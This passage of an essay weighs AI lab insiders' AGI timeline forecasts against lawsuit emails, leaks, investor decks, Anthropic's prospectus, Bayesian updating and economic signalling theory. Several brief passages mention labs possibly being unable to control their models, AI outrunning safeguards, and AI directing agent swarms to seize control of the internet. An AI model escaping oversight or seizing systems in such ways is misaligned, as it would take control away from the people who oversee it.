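Robotaxis are technically the most similar, because they are also AI systems that worked in demonstrations years before they were reliable enough for the public. AI research inside a lab may tolerate more mistakes, since a failed experiment only wastes computing time, whereas a driving error can kill someone. A lab also doesn't need a city's permission to let a model write code. The slow arrival of robotaxis is therefore a weaker guide to automated AI research than to AI that treats patients or runs a power station. Safety could still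 delay a lab's work if it can't control the models, as some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly feared in November 2026.

AI researchers can also try again much sooner than most of these developers could. A small training experiment may take hours or days, and a new generation of models arrives every few months. If an obstacle takes 30 successive attempts to overcome, the work takes ten years at four months per attempt, but about 14 months at two weeks per attempt. An AI lab could therefore miss its date for the same reason NIF did, but by much less.

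The advantage disappears if the problem shows up only in full-scale training runs. At three months per attempt, 30 attempts would take seven and a half years. OpenAI's experience with Orion is more encouraging. When that large model disappointed, the company already had another method in development and soon made progress with it.

### A small and lopsided sample

These cases exaggerate how often insiders are wrong, because they became well known when something went unusually wrong or when documents became public. A company that delivers a product on time attracts much less attention. Intel had introduced several earlier generations of chips about two years apart, so its forecasts would look better if the table included all of them.

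All five cases are also delays, so they can't show how often insiders' forecasts are too cautious. AI has had some breakthroughs that arrived earlier than their developers predicted, including mathematical results that OpenAI's own chief scientist did not expect.

The forecasts also differ in kind. Exxon's projections were scientists' estimates, many written for colleagues. The others were mostly public targets, which managers may set without believing they have even odds of meeting them. If Intel's engineers privately expected 10-nanometre chips in 2019 all along, their private data helped them forecast accurately and the company's announcements were wrong. Only internal estimates from the time could show whether they did expect this.

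## Internal documents from lawsuits, leaks and securities filings

Intel's engineers may have privately expected a later date than the one their company announced, but outsiders cannot check. For AI companies, lawsuits, leaks and securities law have made public some records of what insiders expected. Outsiders can compare what insiders wrote for colleagues, partners and investors with what they told everyone else at about the same time.

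A document can show what its writer believed or intended, but not that the belief was correct. How well it shows belief depends on its purpose. People may be candid in an email meant only for a colleague, though they often write emails to get something. Board papers show which forecasts directors relied on for a decision. An investor presentation is a sales pitch. A contract shows what two parties wanted to protect themselves against, which may be events that neither thinks likely. A draft announcement is meant for the public, so it mainly reveals facts early. A company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a securities filing, which makes lying riskier but encourages vagueness.

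In the table below, "shorter" means that the record implies an earlier date for powerful AI than the same organisation's public statements did.

| Record | Date | Audience | Compared with public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever's email on building AGI | Mid-2017 | Elon Musk and Greg Brockman | Shorter |
| Profit-based definition of AGI | 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Longer, if read as a forecast |
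| Anthropic's investor presentation | Early 2023 | Possible investors | Shorter at first, then consistent |
| Draft announcement of Claude Mythos | March 2026 | The public, at a later date | Consistent |
| Anthropic's prospectus | October 2026 | Investors and regulators | Consistent, but without dates |

### The emails in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, accusing its leaders of breaking their promise to run it as a non-profit for the benefit of humanity. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury should hear the case. Since the dispute is about promises and control, a verdict for either side would not show whether OpenAI's forecasts were reasonable.

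The emails, some of which Musk's lawyers filed with the court and others of which OpenAI published on its website, are more useful. The most informative for timelines is one that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, sent to Musk and Greg Brockman in mid-2017 under the subject line "The business of building AGI". Sutskever expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. He wrote that in as little as four years, overnight experiments could use so much compute that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, which gives a date between 2023 and 2025.

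OpenAI gave the public no such dates. When it announced its founding in December 2015, it wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. When it published its charter in April 2018, it wrote that the timeline to AGI remained uncertain. These statements don't contradict the email, because someone whose best guess is an early date can still be very uncertain. But a reader of the public statements could not have known that one of OpenAI's most senior researchers thought AGI possible within six to eight years.

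Sutskever's email is good evidence that at least one insider sincerely expected AGI soon. He foresaw some of what AI would learn to do but expected it too early. ChatGPT appeared about two years after his date for convincing chatbots, and robotics is still not completely solved.

There is also some reason to doubt Sutskever's sincerity, because Musk was OpenAI's most important funder and Sutskever argued in the same email for increasing the company's cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips and its staff from 55 to 200 by 2020. A researcher seeking money from a donor has much the same reason to sound confident as an executive seeking money from the stock market. The same doubt applies to other emails to Musk.

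In December 2018, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI published the email in 2024 to help show that Musk had known the company needed billions of dollars. OpenAI's later success doesn't show whether his forecast was wrong, because Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was arguably the dramatic change in resources that he had said it needed.

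### How OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition mattered legally because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. If the board had declared AGI early, Microsoft could have lost access to the most valuable models.

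The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems capable of generating the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and reportedly did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test required the company to have earned the money, OpenAI would not have met it until well into the 2030s.

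A few weeks after the report, Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The contract probably doesn't show that the company privately expected AGI to take much longer. As reported, the test concerned what a system was capable of earning, which might be clear before anyone had earned the money. More importantly, Microsoft had invested billions and wanted a threshold that OpenAI could not easily declare it had crossed, and a high one protects Microsoft equally well whether both companies expect AGI in 2028 or in 2040.

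OpenAI and Microsoft changed these terms in October 2025 so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

This suggests that both sides thought AGI before the early 2030s was likely enough to be worth a clause. That is a weak conclusion, because companies routinely negotiate over unlikely events when a lot of money depends on them. If losing the technology would cost Microsoft $200 billion, a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $10 billion, enough to justify many hours of lawyers' time.

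### Anthropic's 2023 investor presentation

In April 2023, TechCrunch published extracts from an Anthropic fundraising presentation. The company planned a model ten times as capable as the best models of the time and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large portions of the economy. It also believed that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

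In an essay on AI safety published a month earlier, Anthropic had written that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps starting in the coming decade. Investors therefore heard a more definite and somewhat earlier date than the public did. This difference lasted only until that August, when Dario Amodei said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that a model might seem like a generally well-educated human within two or three years.

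Anthropic also gave different audiences different reasons for wanting to be at the frontier. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, published in July 2023, reported that the company wanted to build cutting-edge models because it thought it could not lead on safety through theory alone. It told investors that an early lead would be permanent. Both reasons could be true, and both require the same models, but only the second promises a large financial return.

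The claim about 2025 and 2026 has not held up so far. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models that anyone can download trail the closed ones by about four months, and none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept its lead for long. Anthropic could reply that it was describing the cycles after 2026, which have hardly begun. If automated research lets one company pull far ahead in 2027, the presentation will look much more accurate. For now, the presentation shows that Anthropic's leaders told investors about short timelines when the company had little revenue, and that the prediction supported their request for funding.

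### The Claude Mythos draft

Fortune reported on 26 March 2026 that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft blog post in a data store that anyone could search. In the draft, Anthropic described an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, as by far the most powerful it had developed and warned about the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. A spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing the model and called the model "a step change".

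When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than two weeks later, it made the same main claims and published test results to support them. The leak let outsiders see those claims slightly early, but it was not a strong test of Anthropic's candour. Staff had written the draft for publication, so it would have differed from the announcement only if the company had changed its claims before the launch. Notes from the internal discussion about whether to release the model would have revealed more, as would a forecast of its scores made before training.

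The draft contained no date for AGI. What it offered forecasters was Anthropic's opinion that the improvement was unusually large.

### What the law does to a prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, describes the company's business, finances and risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. A version leaked to news organisations in September, and the company filed publicly on 26 October.

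Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains a false statement of an important fact or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Statements of opinion have more protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion does not count as a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion or if it hid facts that undermine it.

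This discourages exaggeration. If Anthropic promised investors AGI by 2028 and missed the date, the investors could ask in court whether its managers had believed the forecast. In 1995 Congress gave established public companies extra protection for forecasts, but it excluded initial public offerings. Companies also have no general duty to publish their internal forecasts, so a cautious lawyer will advise leaving out a date for AGI, however confident the managers are.

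By contrast, the law encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. John Coffee of Columbia Law School explains in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing risks limits a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included the danger of runaway AI progress whether the managers put its probability at 5% or 50%, so its inclusion is weak evidence of which they believe.

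In a risk factor, a company's statements about the present are better evidence for outsiders than its descriptions of what could happen. Courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as something that "could" happen when it has already happened, so companies have to be careful not to present past events as hypothetical.

### What Anthropic told investors about progress

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". Anthropic had made similar claims in unaudited blog posts, and repeating them in a registration statement makes them more credible. However, "increasingly" is too vague to show whether the models' contribution to research is modest or large.

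The warnings about the future are bolder. Anthropic wrote that, with AI contributing to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that a model could pass its flaws on to the models it helps build. Four weeks later, Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic's staff had doubts about releasing new models. If they already had those doubts when Anthropic wrote its warnings, "could" understated their concern.

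Anthropic also defines the "Powerful AI" it expects to build as systems that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*). These systems would run for weeks with little human help and control robots and laboratory equipment. This is close to the usual meaning of AGI, but none of the published accounts of the filing gives a date for when Anthropic expects to build it.

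Anthropic tells investors only that advanced AI "could" pose existential risks, but Amodei has been more specific in public. Boston 25 News reports that in September he warned that AI able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet might be only six to 12 months away. He has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company is playing down the danger quite a lot to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

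He finds the filing bold about the direction of progress, though. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The company's leaders could be liable for misleading investors about their strategy, so it would be strange for them to repeat the claim in the filing if they talked about automated research only to impress the public. But Anthropic could believe that it needs to automate research to survive and still be unsure whether that will take two years or ten.

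### The call for a slower pace

Amodei's September essay calling for AI companies to slow down seemed to conflict with Anthropic's draft prospectus. *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic told investors it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive. In the public filing, the company added that more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

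Dagens PS reports in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* that Anthropic addressed the apparent contradiction when it launched that model. The company said it did not want to slow down today's models, only those that could fully automate AI research. It called for a slowdown largely because it expected that developers could soon train such models. The call was therefore partly a claim that timelines are short, but it did not commit Anthropic to changing its own release schedule.

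The filing is consistent with this. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. A company that expected dangerous AI next year would still keep releasing models if it thought slowing down without its rivals was useless, so outsiders can't infer from Anthropic's steady releases that it privately expects dangerous AI to be far off.

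The timing also doesn't settle whether the warnings are sincere. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that Anthropic submitted its confidential draft on a Monday in June and by Friday had said publicly that the world should have the option to pause frontier AI development. Such a warning can advertise the power of a company's product, but it can also frighten investors and attract regulators. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, quoted in Dagens PS, was shocked by warnings from Anthropic's researchers but still thought that some of the warnings might be marketing before the share sale.

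### Money committed to the forecast

Contracts to rent chips could be stronger evidence of what Anthropic believes, because being wrong would be expensive. Yeni Şafak reports that the company has committed since late 2025 to spending at least $417 billion, which it must pay regardless of business conditions. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. Other reports give higher totals, partly because they include contracts that Anthropic could cancel.

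However, revenue has grown so quickly that these contracts can make sense without AGI. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put the cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, which is $45–64 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, the agreements would take up 67% to 96% of it. Anthropic clearly expects to sell much more AI than it does now, but it would need that growth even if its products were only ordinary software that customers like.

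According to Dagens PS, the hoped-for valuation rests on a revenue forecast of $190–200 billion for 2028, about three times the third-quarter pace. Tripling revenue in two years would be remarkable for any large company, but one might expect much more if AI were going to be better than humans at essentially everything by then, as Amodei has suggested it might be within a few years.

This could mean that the people valuing the company have longer timelines than its chief executive, or that they expect competition to keep prices low. Yeni Şafak reports that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Anthropic might also keep its best models for internal use and earn little from them directly. Financial forecasters also tend to give figures that a company can beat, for the same reasons managers do in their earnings forecasts. The 2028 figure is therefore a mild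 sign of caution, not a hidden AGI forecast.

### What litigants and leakers choose to release

Nobody has published a random sample of a lab's documents. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers looked for evidence of broken promises, while OpenAI looked for evidence that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. After Musk's lawyers quoted from Brockman's private notes from 2017, OpenAI published longer passages in January 2026 and accused Musk of leaving out context.

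The AGI dates in the published emails may be skewed early, because Musk at first had a reason to care about them. He argued in his original complaint that GPT-4 was already AGI, and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, so documents in which OpenAI's leaders described AGI as close would have helped him. An email in which Sutskever expected AGI in 2040 would have been much less useful to Musk, and OpenAI had little reason to publish one either. If neither side had cared about AGI dates, the dates could have been fairly unbiased even though the emails were selected for a lawsuit.

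Leakers have motives too, and outsiders usually can't tell what those motives are. Someone who passed on the profit-based definition while OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating their relationship may have wanted to influence the talks. Journalists also choose the most striking parts to report. A company presentation predicting steady progress for 20 years would probably never have become news, so the documents we have are likely to make private timelines look shorter and more dramatic than they are. With an accidental leak, such as the Mythos draft, there is no leaker's motive to consider, but journalists still choose what to report.

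METR avoided much of this problem in August by comparing the private and public versions of the same Anthropic report, and it found the private one less reassuring. No similar comparison exists for the emails, which are also old. The public first read Sutskever's 2017 forecast more than seven years after he wrote it, when most of the dates in it had passed. Internal forecasts from 2026 may take as long to appear.

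Securities filings arrive sooner, but so far they cover only one of the main independent labs. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, but Altman then said it would not list its shares this year because of safety concerns. The law also restricts what executives may say outside the filing during the offering process. Anthropic cited these quiet-period rules when it declined to explain its filing to the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

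## How much weight outsiders should give insider testimony

Emails and securities filings can help show whether insiders mean what they say. Outsiders who are satisfied that insiders are sincere still have to decide how far to move their own forecasts. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate this, but they must first choose a likelihood ratio, and it is easy to choose one that is far too large.

### A procedure and an example

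1. Fix the event and the date. "AGI soon" is too vague to test. A better event is the "superhuman AI researcher", which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define for the AI Futures Project. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
2. Write down a probability that uses only public evidence, before listening to the insider.
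3. Estimate how likely the insider would have been to say the same thing if progress at the lab had been ordinary.
4. Reduce the likelihood ratio for selection, for overlap with other insiders, and for anything the speaker gains from being believed.
5. Take out whatever the insider bases on public evidence, because the starting forecast already includes it.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2028. An insider then predicts that one will. The outsider guesses that insiders who go by their lab's data would make this prediction 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability to about 43%.

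Now suppose that three in eight insiders would have made this prediction whatever the data showed, because of who applies to labs, what colleagues think or what the shares are worth. An insider then has a 75% chance of making the prediction if the event is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability of the event rises only to 27%.

If half the strength of the insider's case comes from published results, such as the Riemann proof, the private half has a ratio of about 1.2 (the square root of 1.5). Hearing from more insiders helps, but less than it seems to, because colleagues' errors are correlated. Ten colleagues might provide only as much evidence as two independent sources.

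| What the outsider assumes | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The insider goes by the data | 3 | 43% |
| Three in eight would say it anyway | 1.5 | 27% |
| Half of the case was also public | 1.2 | 23% |
| Ten such insiders count as ten | 58 | 94% |
| Ten such insiders count as two | 2.25 | 36% |

The third step is the hardest because nobody can observe what an insider would have said in a year with less progress, though old statements give some idea. For example, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis still sounded confident about AGI after the disappointing reports on Orion. Their confidence may have been justified, but an outsider should suspect that executives sound confident in most years, which would put their ratio close to 1.

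### News that was already predictable

When traders already expect a piece of news, they call it "priced in", and the price hardly moves when the news arrives. Forecasts should work the same way. Suppose that in August a forecaster gave automated AI research by 2028 a 30% chance. She thought METR's investigation of Anthropic was 80% likely to find a large acceleration, which would raise her forecast to 45%, and 20% likely to find nothing unusual, which would lower it to 10%. Her expected forecast after the investigation was 38% (0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 10), so she should already have been at 38%. METR's confirmation would then have raised her forecast by 7 points instead of 15.

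The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes this mistake in the reaction to METR's report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he asks readers whether they needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them. He thinks they should have made many of these changes months earlier.

The complaint is fair when aimed at people who expected METR to confirm the labs' claims, but not everyone did. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. A forecaster can react strongly to such unlikely news and still be consistent. If the news would bring the expected date three years closer, a forecaster who gives it a 4% chance only has to move the date about six weeks later if the news doesn't come.

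The dispute is about whether 4% was reasonable in August. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research was consistent with a wide range of speedups, and the much larger gains its staff reported came from informal polls. Even readers who expected an acceleration had some reason to react to METR's report, because it made it less likely that the labs were exaggerating. This outside check should have had the most effect on readers who had discounted the labs' claims most heavily for self-interest.

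A reader who moves towards short timelines because of METR's report, then again because of Lifland and again because of Cotra, has counted Anthropic's data three times. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and his group names the report as the biggest single reason for its new forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, although she had not seen the unredacted version.

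### Believing a speaker who has something to gain

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, independent assessments of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because people can check a prediction even if they can't follow the reasoning behind it. People who don't understand astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. Insiders have no such record on AGI, but outsiders can ask them for forecasts that can be checked within months, such as the next model's score on a named test, and give more weight to insiders whose forecasts prove accurate.

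Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed mathematically that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar enough things, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

Suppose the pace of progress at a lab is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3 times the old rate, and only the chief executive knows it. She wants outsiders to believe a figure 0.2 higher than the truth. If they believed exact figures, she would add 0.2 to each, so they can't take an exact figure literally. She can credibly tell them only whether progress is "slow" (below 1.6) or "fast" (above it). Outsiders who hear "slow" expect a pace of 1.3, and those who hear "fast" expect 2.3. At 1.6 she would like them to believe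 1.8, which is equally far from 1.3 and 2.3, so she has no reason to misuse either word.

An optimistic speaker's "slow" is more precise than her "fast", because "slow" covers only 30% of the possible range and "fast" covers 70%. If she wanted outsiders to believe a figure 0.5 or more above the truth, they could learn nothing from what she said. The reverse pattern holds for a company that wants to look safe, so outsiders should give more weight to an admission of rapid progress in a risk report than to the same claim in a presentation to investors.

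### What outsiders can infer from silence

If a lab could prove its claims, outsiders could also learn from its silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why in 1981. Suppose a lab's pace is equally likely to be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 times the old rate, and the lab wants to look fast and loses nothing by publishing proof. If it stays silent, outsiders at first assume the average, 2, so a lab at 2.5 or 3 would publish. Once outsiders realise this, silence implies a pace of 2 or less, with an average of 1.5, so a lab at 2 would publish too. A lab at 1.5 would then publish for the same reason, and only a lab at 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing.

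Trade secrets weaken this inference because publishing can reveal them, which hurts the lab. If publishing hurt as much as looking 0.6 slower, a lab at 2 would stay silent, and outsiders could conclude only that a silent lab is somewhere between 1 and 2. If it hurt as much as looking 1.1 slower, no lab would publish, and outsiders would learn nothing from silence.

Outsiders also need to know what the lab wants them to think. Silence suggests slow progress if the lab wants to impress investors, but fast progress if it wants to reassure regulators. Anthropic wanted to do both in the autumn of 2026, so its redactions don't clearly indicate slow or fast progress. However, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders at least know what sort of evidence exists. If Anthropic withheld a figure that would be useless to a competitor, protecting trade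 secrets would not explain the omission, and outsiders could reasonably ask for another reason.

### Stronger and weaker testimony

These theories suggest ranking insiders' statements by how specific and checkable they are, what they cost the speaker, and whether they go against the speaker's interest. Here are some from 2026, roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Testimony | Specific | Checkable by outsiders | Costly to the speaker | Against the speaker's interest |
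|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data on its AI's performance on real internal tasks | Yes | Partly | Somewhat | Yes, where progress looks slow |
| OpenAI's loss figures | Yes | Partly | Yes, they help rivals | Partly |
| Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold | Partly | Partly | Yes, if misleading | Unclear |
| Anthropic staff's claim to be about 12 times as productive | Yes | Hardly | No | No |
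| Jakub Pachocki's forecast of an avalanche of advances "as soon as 2027" | Partly | Later | No | No |
| An executive's remark that AGI is a few years away | No | Hardly | No | No |

OpenAI's data on real tasks deserves the most weight because a company that sells AI has little to gain from showing that its AI does worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam uses this data and similar figures from Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company had not published any that was as detailed.

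Anthropic's statement about its threshold is useful because the threshold has a published definition. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Outsiders can compare METR's findings with this definition, as Cotra did. But Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" meet the threshold, which commits it to very little.

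Outsiders can compare a specific figure with other figures even when nobody can verify it directly, which makes it more useful than a vague claim. Cotra does this with the staff's claim to be 12 times as productive. She starts from METR's finding that overall progress doubled although compute was not growing any faster, which means better methods must be arriving about two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

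That is surprisingly close to 12, and it answers part of the objection that a twelvefold gain should have sped up research much more than METR found. But Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain, and METR had already seen the staff's answers when it settled on a doubling. Her calculation therefore makes the poll more believable but doesn't independently confirm it.

### Three ways to turn testimony into evidence

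Published figures let outsiders do their own analysis. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that its loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks the company for accepting this real disadvantage. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham could then measure the steep fall in loss without access to OpenAI's systems or permission to publish.

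OpenAI chose what to release and when, which weakens this evidence. If it published only in years of rapid progress, the figures would exaggerate the trend. A commitment to publish every quarter would solve much of this problem, because a missing release would be informative. Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, so a lab would need to publish other measures too.

Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work inside a lab and see data it won't publish. Anthropic has promised to host some, and thezvi reported in December that OpenAI would allow them in at least some form. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, said METR's investigation was separate from this commitment but illustrated the benefits. An evaluator who stays at a lab could also record staff predictions about the next model before anyone tests it, which a later visitor can't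 do.

California's advisers made a similar case for outside checks before the state passed its AI law. Their March 2025 draft, covered in Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report*, described how the tobacco and energy industries had undermined evidence of the harm they caused. The advisers thought third-party assessments could have given decision-makers the evidence they lacked.

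The value of embedded evaluators depends on their contracts. If METR had not kept the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions, readers could have mistaken the published evidence for all the evidence.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report the risks of models they use internally, but it gives the public little information about timelines. Developers can send the state their risk summaries every three months or propose another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The bill summary on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation, says that developers submit these summaries confidentially and that the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

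The summaries also cover risk, not the pace of progress, though an official who read several in a row might notice progress speeding up or slowing down. The public gets safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model before its release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers can redact the frameworks to protect trade secrets. Embedded evaluators are the most promising of these channels for forecasting, because they can investigate what caused a trend and compare a lab's private estimates with its public ones. Published figures are the easiest for everyone else to check.

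### Insider and outsider forecasts compared

The forecasts below are for different events, so their dates can't be compared directly. The Metaculus dates come from the site's question list of July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | An earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" | March 2028 (a target) | In 2017 its research director thought AGI possible by 2023–2025 |
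| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than humans at essentially everything | Within a few years of January 2026, if the trend continues | Anthropic told investors in 2023 that nobody could catch the leaders of 2025–2026 |
| AI Futures | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Its August 2026 model gave METR's later finding less than 4% |
| AI Futures | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Its *AI 2027* scenario expected faster progress in 2025 |
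| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a conversation test and some exams and learns a video game | August 2028 | See below |
| Metaculus | General AI, which passes a harder conversation test and exams and assembles a model car | October 2032 | Around 2020 it expected AGI to take about 50 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Its median expert expected slower growth in time horizons in 2026 |

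Over five years, Metaculus forecasters cut their estimate of the time until AGI from about 50 years to about five, according to 80,000 Hours, so they were also slow to anticipate AI progress.

The forecasts differ partly because they define their targets differently. A superhuman AI researcher doesn't need to be able to assemble a model car or do an accountant's job. But the AI that AI Futures expects to automate all white-collar work is fairly close to the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, and their forecast dates are still about two decades apart. That is partly because the Institute surveyed its panel before METR's report and AI Futures made its forecast afterwards.

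AI Futures has been wrong in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had been only about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario assumed, and later data raised this to about 75%. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The group's forecasts moved sharply after METR then published its report.

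Publishing these changes lets outsiders see how much a single piece of evidence can move the forecasts. If a careful forecaster's median can shift by three years within a few months, nobody should treat the new median as precise. The group's methods also give different dates. Extrapolating AI's growing skill at choosing research ideas gives July or September 2027, while extrapolating the productivity gains that lab staff report gives mid-2028. AI Futures now relies heavily on data and self-reports from Anthropic, so it has become a less independent check on the insiders.

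Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are now overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. AI Futures' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If there is no such slowdown and no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, outsiders will have good reason to give the group's methods less weight.

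### Whom to defer to

Outsiders are often sensible to defer to insiders on questions about the next model, because insiders do most of the research and see the results first. Deferring is harder on questions about AGI, because insiders who have seen the same data still disagree, and an outsider has to choose which of them to follow. That choice may depend on who is most confident or speaks in public most often.

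Others would defer to forecasters with good track records. AGI depends on research, chip supply, regulation and how companies adopt new tools, and no lab employee has a forecasting record across all of these. An average of many partly independent forecasts is also likely to beat one expert's opinion. The main objection is that forecasters with a good record in geopolitics may not be as good at forecasting AI, where the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel has underestimated recent progress. A few specialists have predicted benchmark results more accurately, but that doesn't show how much to trust them on AGI.

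A third option is to reason independently and be open about any deference to others. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests that few people who state a timeline have worked it out themselves. If so, people may be learning from one another's opinions even though those opinions all come from the same ten or so people. The post proposes asking people both what their timelines are and how they reached them. It counts "I don’t have independent views and I honestly don’t know who to defer to" as a good answer.

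Independent reasoning takes time, though, and people easily overrate their own. The lack of a clear expert on AGI does not make a newcomer's guess any better. Most outsiders would do well to start from forecasters with track records, adjust for public evidence those forecasters had not yet seen, and update on insider testimony mainly when a lab's data can answer the question. They can then report their estimates from before and after hearing the testimony. The outsider in the example could say that public evidence led her to give a 20% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and that she raised it to 27% after hearing from one employee at one lab.
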